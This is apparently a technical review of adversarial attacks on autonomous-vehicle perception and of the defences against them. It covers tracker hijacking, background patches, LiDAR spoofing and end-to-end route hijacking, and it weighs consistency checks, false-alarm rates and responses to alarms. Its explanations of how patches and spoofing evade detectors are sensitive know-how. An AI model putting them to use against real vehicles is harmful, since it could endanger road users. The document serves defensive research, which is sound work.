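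Removing behaviour lowered the share of correct labels from 98% to 83%, a larger drop than removing texture (to 87%) but a smaller one than removing size. Most remaining errors confuse cars with trucks, which have similar sizes and move alike. For large patches on nuScenes, the paper reports a false negative rate of 5.4%, which is inconsistent with its other figures. It defines false negatives as objects that both the detector and PhySense mislabel, but it also reports that PhySense corrected 98.3% of the mislabelled objects, which leaves only 1.7%.

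PhySense takes 0.037 seconds per frame on average on a computer with a powerful graphics card. That is slightly longer than the interval between frames at 30 frames per second, but PhySense can start on a new frame before it has finished the last. To save time, it keeps an object's earlier label if that label matched the detector's in previous frames. In a simulator, running PhySense moved the vehicle's path by less than 3 cm on average in each direction.

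Yu and colleagues also used the cameras of a Tesla Model 3 to record 8.6 hours of driving, with printed, displayed and projected patterns on other cars. They ran PhySense with YOLOv3 on the recordings, so they did not test Tesla's own software. The results were slightly worse than on the datasets, mainly because passing objects blocked the view. Displayed and projected patterns often failed in daylight.

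The adaptive attacks had little success. When the attacker tried to disrupt the texture and behaviour classifiers, 12% of the perturbations evaded PhySense at least once. When the attacker optimised against PhySense's final output, 7% did. A third attack, on the labels that PhySense carries over from earlier frames, never succeeded. However, parts of PhySense do not provide gradients, so Yu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which tries many candidates and recombines the best. The search often got stuck in the third attack, and they expect the second attack would do better with more time. An attacker could also replace the parts without gradients with differentiable approximations, but nobody seems to have tried that.

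### Attacks shorter than the tracker's memory

If a tracker ignores brief errors, a check might ignore them too and so avoid false alarms. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, propose that only attacks lasting longer than the reserved age R should count. Their method applies feature squeezing to each frame and measures the distance Dᵢ between the objects detected before and after squeezing. The measure gives less weight to small objects, which often change even in clean images. The rule then combines the frames:

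y = Πᵢ sgn(Dᵢ − θ)

Here θ is the threshold, and sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The product is +1 if all three frames in a window exceed the threshold, but it is also +1 if only one does, because the two negative signs cancel. The formula therefore doesn't express the rule. Replacing each sign with 1 for a frame above the threshold and 0 for any other frame would fix this.

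The tests used a window of three frames, while R usually covers 60. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy rose from 72.1% with one frame to 85.4% with three. This supports combining evidence from several frames, but it doesn't test whether an attack must outlast the tracker's memory.

The tracker hijacking attack that Jia and colleagues introduced contradicts that idea. It erases the target's box and creates a similar one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track. The shift changes the Kalman filter's velocity estimate. Once the attack stops, the real box may be too far from the predicted position to match. The false track then continues for up to R frames (2 seconds), while the real object needs H frames (0.2 seconds) to get a new track.

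A patch on a parked car could thus make it seem to pull out into the road, and a patch on the car ahead could make it seem to leave the lane. In simulations on 20 driving clips, attacks on three consecutive frames nearly always worked, while attacks that ignored the tracker worked at most 25% of the time. Sometimes one frame was enough. Li and Velipasalar chose their three-frame window because of this finding, but it also shows that an attack much shorter than R can still do harm.

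Man and colleagues expect PercepGuard to detect some hijacking, because a patch fixed to an object could not easily keep a false track consistent. They did not test this. But in the parked-car example, the label stays "car" and the track resembles a car pulling out, so label and motion agree.

*VOGUES* addresses attacks on trackers more directly. It estimates an object's components separately from the detector and tracker, then uses an LSTM to check that the components behave consistently over time. It reports an average recall of 96.78% with a false positive rate of 3.29%, and adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers.

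Newer attacks on tracking might defeat PercepGuard. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) describes perturbations that break a continuous track into pieces and create spurious tracks. PercepGuard would have too little data to classify pieces shorter than about five frames. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage that manipulates the trajectory a vehicle perceives as its viewpoint changes. If an attacker can choose the false trajectory freely, they could make the motion match the false label.

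### Comparing the camera with another sensor

A second sensor can provide context that a patch aimed at the camera doesn't affect. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Attackers can also target LiDAR by sending false pulses that add the points of a nonexistent car, but the false car has to fit the geometry and motion of the real scene.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists a defence called Shadow-Catcher, which looks for ghost objects by checking for shadows. A solid object blocks the laser, so the area behind it should contain no points. If the scanner still measures the road behind a supposed car, the car is probably fake.

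Another check, 3D-TC2 from *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), uses the scene's motion to work out which objects should be present and compares them with those the system detects in the point cloud. A car that appears in the middle of the road without having driven there fails the check. The prototype detected false cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, at 41 frames per second. The tests did not include an attacker who injects false points over consecutive frames and could thereby make a false car approach gradually.

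A second sensor also has faults of its own. When Yu and colleagues ran PhySense on LiDAR boxes combined with camera images, accuracy fell to 85.6% because the LiDAR model missed some objects even without an attack. A single attack can also affect both the camera and LiDAR, as in one Yu and colleagues cite that alters the shape of a traffic cone.

### Where motion gives little evidence

Motion can't reveal that the detector has reported the stop sign as a speed limit sign. Both kinds of sign stand still, and their bounding boxes grow and drift in the same way as a car approaches. Man and colleagues' CARLA data puts all traffic signs in one class, so PercepGuard could not have flagged this error. They argue that broad categories are enough for safety, but as with SCENE-BERT, that holds for vehicles and not for road signs. The car's own speed doesn't help either, because it only confirms that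 the sign is stationary.

The same problem arises with a parked car and a person waiting at the kerb, because only the shape of the bounding box distinguishes them. The adaptive attack on PercepGuard worked by changing that shape. PhySense has the advantage here because it also uses physical size and texture.

An object that has just appeared has no track to examine. If a child steps out from behind a van and the detector reports a bicycle, PercepGuard needs about five frames before it can check that label against the object's motion. At the frame rate of its datasets, five frames span 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. PhySense could use size and texture sooner, but it too needs several frames to estimate velocity and acceleration.

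PercepGuard's clearest gap is hidden objects. Man and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply to them, because an undetected object has neither a class nor a track. If the attack begins after tracking has started, the tracker keeps the object for up to R frames, but an object hidden from the start is never tracked at all. Man and colleagues suggest using LiDAR to look for objects the camera has missed, assuming the attacker hasn't compromised both sensors.

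Some newer driving systems use end-to-end models, which go from camera images to driving decisions without necessarily producing a list of objects. Without an object label, PercepGuard can't check whether an object's class matches its motion. *Beyond Crash* (2026) presents JackZebra, an attack on end-to-end systems in which a car drives ahead of the victim's car and displays patches that steer the victim's car towards a destination the attacker chooses. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes, and the researchers also demonstrated it on a small physical vehicle.

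*AD²* (2026) proposes a check for end-to-end systems that works directly on the images. A transformer compares images from three cameras with overlapping views across two successive time steps and learns to recognise inconsistencies caused by attacks. A perturbation in one camera's image should conflict with the neighbouring cameras' images. But JackZebra's patch is a real object in the scene, so overlapping cameras would all show it, and it would still be there at the next time step.

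## False alarms, unusual scenes and attacks placed in the background

Most of the tests so far used large numbers of attacked inputs. On the road almost every input is clean, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. SCEME's best result at a strict threshold was a recall of 54% on perturbed stop signs at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even at that rate, a detector would flag about one in every 1,000 clean inputs.

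### How many alarms are real

Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second and the check examines 10 regions in each. That makes 18,000 regions a minute, so a false positive rate of 0.1% gives 18 false alarms a minute. Faster R-CNN can propose hundreds of regions per frame, and 300 would give 540 false alarms a minute at the same rate.

Let π be the share of regions that an attacker has altered, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

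πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If the attacker has altered one region in 10,000, the check raises on average 0.54 real alarms and 10 false ones for every 10,000 regions, so about 5% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 18,500. Most vehicles probably encounter far fewer attacks than this, which would lower the share of real alarms further.

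The best threshold therefore depends on how common attacks are. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) works this out for a check that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of an image classifier. A clean image counts as a success if the classifier is right and the check raises no alarm, and an attacked image counts as one if the classifier is right or the check flags it. The table shows the success rates on small photographs when the attack is the fast gradient sign method. The first row follows from the classifier's accuracy without a check.

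| False positive rate | Clean images | Attacked images | Overall, 1% attacked | Overall, 50% attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 92.5% | 25.8% | 91.8% | 59.1% |
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 91.6% | 81.6% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 84.7% | 90.9% |

When 1% of images are attacks, the classifier does slightly better without the check. The stricter setting helps only when attacks exceed about 1.6% of images. This measure gives a needless alarm the same weight as a successful attack, which is wrong for a car that could hit someone. A defender has to decide how much worse a successful attack is than a needless alarm before choosing a threshold.

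### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A check could wait to raise an alarm until it has flagged the same region in several consecutive frames. If the chance of a false flag in one frame is *f*, and errors in different frames are independent, the chance of *k* false flags in a row is fᵏ. The table continues the example with 18,000 regions a minute and assumes that each attack lasts at least *k* frames.

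| Flags required in a row | Average time between false alarms | Chance of catching an attack in that many frames | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.3 seconds | 54% | 5% |
| 2 | 56 minutes | 29% | 97% |
| 3 | 39 days | 16% | over 99.9% |

The drop in recall matters less for longer attacks, because the check has more chances to detect them. Over 30 frames, or one second, it has about a 95% chance of raising three flags in a row at least once.

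But errors in neighbouring frames are not independent. A sofa left on the pavement looks out of place for as long as the camera can see it. If each false flag has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame, the 18 false flags a minute come in runs of 10 frames on average, or 1.8 runs a minute. Since 81% of the runs last at least three frames, the check raises a false alarm about every 40 seconds instead of every 39 days. Missed attacks also tend to persist, so the 95% is too optimistic as well.

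Waiting before raising an alarm prevents false alarms caused by brief errors, but not those caused by unusual scenes. It also lets short attacks through, particularly under a rule that ignores any attack shorter than the tracker's memory.

*USAD* (2026) combines evidence by testing a batch of 50 images together against clean ones. With a false alarm rate of 5% per batch, it detected 30% of batches when a strong attack changed each pixel by at most 1 step out of 255, and all of them at 2 steps. A camera at 30 frames a second would fill 36 batches a minute and so produce 1.8 false alarms a minute at that rate. However, the experiment used randomly drawn images, whereas 50 consecutive frames show almost the same scene and so contain much less independent evidence.

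### Bad weather and different cameras

A false positive rate measured on one set of images applies only to similar images. *A Few Large Shifts* gives a guarantee for new clean images that come from the same source as the measured set. The defender computes the check's score on *n* clean images, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The score of a new clean image then has at most a probability α of exceeding the threshold. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1%, the defender needs at least 999 clean images.

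The guarantee on the false positive rate can fail badly when the images change. With the threshold set for a rate of 5%, the actual rate was 5.2% after a change in brightness and 6.5% after blurring, but 35% with random noise and 79% with pixelation. Setting a new threshold on images with the same change brought every rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. A vehicle with a new camera might therefore need a new threshold, but weather can change during a single journey, so the vehicle would need a way to choose the right one.

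*A Few Large Shifts* doesn't test a context check, which might respond differently. Fog doesn't make a stop sign less likely beside a pedestrian crossing, but it can hide the crossing or cause object detector mistakes that the check then flags. Moving to another country could also matter if the check has learned which signs and road markings go together in one place. Nobody seems to have measured a context check's false positive rate systematically across cities, weather and cameras, but PercepGuard's rate was 5% in one team's test and 23.3% in another's.

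The closest evidence from driving comes from a different kind of monitor. *Lost in Fog* (2026) studies models that produce both a driving path and a verbal explanation, and tests whether changes in the explanation reveal an unsafe path. The monitor's false positive rate rose from 3.7% in light fog to 10.2% in heavy fog, while recall fell from 76.5% to 60.0%. With camera noise, the false positive rate rose from 4.1% to 27.1%. The results are offline because the monitor compares each degraded image with a clean version, which a real vehicle would not have.

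*Provable Adversarial Detection* concludes that its check does not confuse natural corruption with attacks. It bases this on an accuracy of 96.4% under random noise, but gives no figures for the snow, frost and fog images in the same collection. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on bad weather, which usually reports an average over many thresholds instead of the errors at the threshold in use. Test sets of real photographs are also small. One collection of fog photographs has 101 images, so a single false alarm would mean a false alarm rate of about 1%.

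### Real objects in unusual places

False alarms are hard to eliminate because a context check measures how unusual something is, not whether anyone meant to deceive the system. Researchers have used the same measurements on harmless images. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) looks for objects, such as an elephant in a room, whose predicted label changes when the model takes the surroundings into account.

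Checks that don't use context have the same ambiguity. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) found that its check for attacks also flagged nearly all ordinary corruptions of handwritten digits, and presented this as an advantage. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) used its attack score to measure the harm from changes in the data. Scores were about three to six times higher for images where the corruption made a correct answer wrong. Such an alarm can be useful even when there is no attacker, but it shouldn't count as proof of an attack.

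Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how unusual objects affect the object detector itself. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. At many positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labeled the elephant a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book at some positions, and its label for a chair changed to "couch".

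If the detector correctly reports an elephant in this scene, a context check is likely to raise an alarm. If the detector mistakes the elephant for a chair, the list of objects looks normal, and SCENE-BERT would probably accept it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues measured the effect on other objects by moving pasted objects across 29 images and comparing the detector's boxes with those for the original image. Their score is the average overlap (IoU) between matching boxes of the same class, with a penalty for missing or extra boxes. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions. The figure was only 4.5% when the pasted object covered no other objects, so much of the effect came from covering them. The sharp edges around a pasted object may also have confused the detector, so an object that was really in the scene might have a smaller effect.

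Newer models that take images and text still have difficulty with unusual scenes. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four such models whether certain objects were in a picture. On 50 ordinary questions, the models' F1 scores were between 96 and 100. The scores fell to between 58 and 61 when the researchers used the same pictures but asked about objects whose presence or absence was unexpected in the scene. GPT-5 recognised a computer mouse in an office but missed a large train there, and it reported a ball on a baseball field where there was none.

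On a larger set of 2,000 questions, the best model scored 79.6 and GPT-5 scored 78.6. The questions about objects that were in the image favoured smaller objects and objects that GPT-5 had judged unlikely from a list of the image's other contents. The scores therefore don't represent performance on ordinary scenes, but they show a problem with using such a model as the check. The model may reject a real object because it is unexpected, or accept a false one because it fits the scene.

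### When suspicion falls on a clean object

An attack can also cause a false alarm about an object the attacker didn't alter. In one example, SCEME flagged an unaltered person beside a misclassified horse. Li and colleagues used a strict threshold in that example, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. They say such errors are rare because an object's appearance and the rest of its context usually outweigh one inconsistent relationship.

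The problem could be worse for a check that relies only on which classes occur together. If a scene contains just a boat and a sofa, each is unexpected given the other, so the check can't determine from the pair alone which label is false. A third object may resolve the ambiguity, but an attacker who can change two of the three labels can make the remaining correct one look wrong.

Flagging the wrong object is dangerous if the system discards only that object. In the SCEME example, the system would ignore a real person and might keep the false label on the horse. The error is not serious if the system treats the whole frame as suspect, because the frame does contain an attack.

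### Patches that do not touch the target

Another experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues shows how an object's surroundings can affect its label. YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when the researchers blanked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked out the background inside it. When they then put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog", although the pixels inside had stayed the same.

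The features that YOLOv2 uses for each object depend on the whole image, so an attacker can stop it from recognising an object without covering that object. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They placed a digital patch in the top-left corner of the image and optimised it to stop YOLOv2 from recognising one class of object. The patch covered less than 6% of the image, and they used only images where it didn't overlap any object of that class.

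The same patch worked across many images. For each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, Saha and colleagues computed a patch on one half of the images and tested it on the other. The average accuracy score fell from 76.9 to 56.2 out of 100. The effect varied widely between classes. The score for aeroplanes fell from 79.3 to 29.7, while the score for dining tables barely changed. In a related test with a separate patch for each image, plain white patches and random noise had no such effect, so the optimised pattern caused the damage, not the covering of the corner.

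On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the score fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. Saha and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print such a patch and put it on a wall or billboard. They didn't test this on a road, where the patch would move through the picture and change size as a car approached.

These attacks show that context can help attackers as well as defenders. A pedestrian crossing can help a check recognise a false speed limit sign, but if the model takes the crossing into account, an attacker can also put a patch there. A patch in the background could change the detector features that SCEME relies on, so it might both hide the target and alter the evidence of the attack. Nobody seems to have tested SCEME against such a patch.

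### Making the object detector rely less on context

Saha and colleagues' main defence is to train YOLOv2 to base each detection on the pixels inside its box. During training, they measure how strongly each detection's confidence score depends on every location in an intermediate layer. They then reward the model for increasing the share of this influence that comes from inside the box. If 60% comes from inside, the loss term is −0.6, and training pushes it towards −1.

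The table compares this method with the alternatives, using scores averaged over the 20 classes. Saha and colleagues computed new patches for each version of the model.

| Object detector | Clean images | With a corner patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Trained to rely on the inside of the box | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Trained on images with objects pasted into them | 65.7 | 60.4 |
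| Later layers restricted to a smaller area | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Trained on attacked images | 70.5 | 50.5 |

Restricting the area that the later layers can use removes the effect of the patch, but the detector then does worse on clean images than the main defence does under attack. The main defence lowers performance on clean images by less than one point and recovers about 40% of the loss caused by the patch. The remaining loss shows that the detector still depends on an object's surroundings.

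Looking for the patch itself was less successful. A network trained to recognise corner patches found 98% of them, but only 6% after Saha and colleagues included this network in the attack. The adapted patches were almost as harmful as the original ones.

A separate context check could complement the main defence. If the object detector relies mostly on the object and the check relies mostly on the surroundings, a patch in one place is less likely to fool both. The check would need its own features instead of sharing the detector's. An attacker who can change the whole image could still target both.

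### Guarantees against hidden objects

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) checks an ordinary object detector with a second model, which estimates whether there is an object at each location using features that each depend on only a small part of the image. The system raises an alarm if the second model finds a cluster of likely object locations that doesn't match any of the detector's boxes. This check is designed to find hidden objects, which are difficult for most context checks to detect.

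A patch can affect fewer features when each feature depends on only a small area of the image. If a patch is *p* pixels wide, each feature depends on an area *r* pixels wide and neighbouring areas start *s* pixels apart, the patch can affect at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features in each direction. For a patch 32 pixels wide, areas 33 pixels wide and a spacing of 8 pixels, the limit is 8 features across and 8 down. If each feature depended on an area 416 pixels wide, the limit would be 56 in each direction. Only 52 features fit across an image of that width, so one patch could affect them all.

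This limit lets Xiang and Mittal prove that, for certain objects, the system will either detect part of the object or raise an alarm, whether the patch is on the object, near it or far away. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the entire defence, but it doesn't cover attacks that use more than one patch or only change a label. The defence reduces performance on clean images by less than 1%, partly because it raises no alarm when the second model misses an object that the detector has found.

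Xiang and Mittal criticise Saha and colleagues' defence for lacking a guarantee and considering only non-adaptive patches in the corner. The first criticism is fair, but Saha and colleagues did compute patches against each defended model. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) also addresses hidden objects, but uses masks to remove the patch's influence. Its guarantees are fairly stable whether the patch is near the object or far from it, but weaker when the patch is on top of the object, because it can then cover the evidence needed for detection.

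### What to do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm a wrong response would do. In the opening example there are about 18.5 false alarms for each real one. Braking on every alarm makes sense only if preventing one attack outweighs the harm of 18.5 needless stops. Checking another sensor is much less disruptive, so it can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false.

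A system that checks single photographs can reject a flagged one and ask for another, or send it to a person. A person can't review an alarm every 3.3 seconds in a moving car, which travels 46 metres in that time at 50 km/h. The car could discard the flagged frame and briefly rely on its tracker, but an attacker who keeps triggering the check would leave the car with increasingly old information.

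A second sensor can help if it doesn't fail in the same situations. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms in the example, fewer than one a minute would remain. It would also need to confirm most real attacks. LiDAR can't do that for a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign, because its distance measurements show only that an object is there. Xiang and Mittal suggest sending the contents of the box to a separate image classifier when the class matters. They argue that a car can stop for an object in its path without knowing the class.

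Slowing down gently gives the car more time to gather evidence, but stopping suddenly can be dangerous. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes tests in which mirrors made a real autonomous vehicle detect an obstacle that wasn't there. In one setup, the false obstacle appeared only when the vehicle was within a few metres, and the vehicle braked extremely hard. It was travelling at 8 km/h in a car park, but the researchers warn that such a stop in traffic would probably cause a rear-end collision.

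Some attackers want the vehicle to stop. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) considers a thief who inserts false images into the camera's video so that the vehicle stops safely and the thief can steal it or its cargo. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) looks for similar weaknesses in path-planning software, where an attack can make the vehicle too cautious to continue. A check that stops the car after every alarm would make such attacks easier, because the attacker would no longer need a convincing stop sign and might only need an object that looked out of place.

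*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that a monitor should make a system safer without making it less available, and should intervene only when necessary. One approach is to strengthen the response as the evidence grows. A first alarm could trigger a comparison with another sensor, continued disagreement could make the car slow down, and an object in the car's path could justify braking regardless of how it is classified. An attacker could still cause delays, but would find it harder to force an emergency stop with a single strange object.
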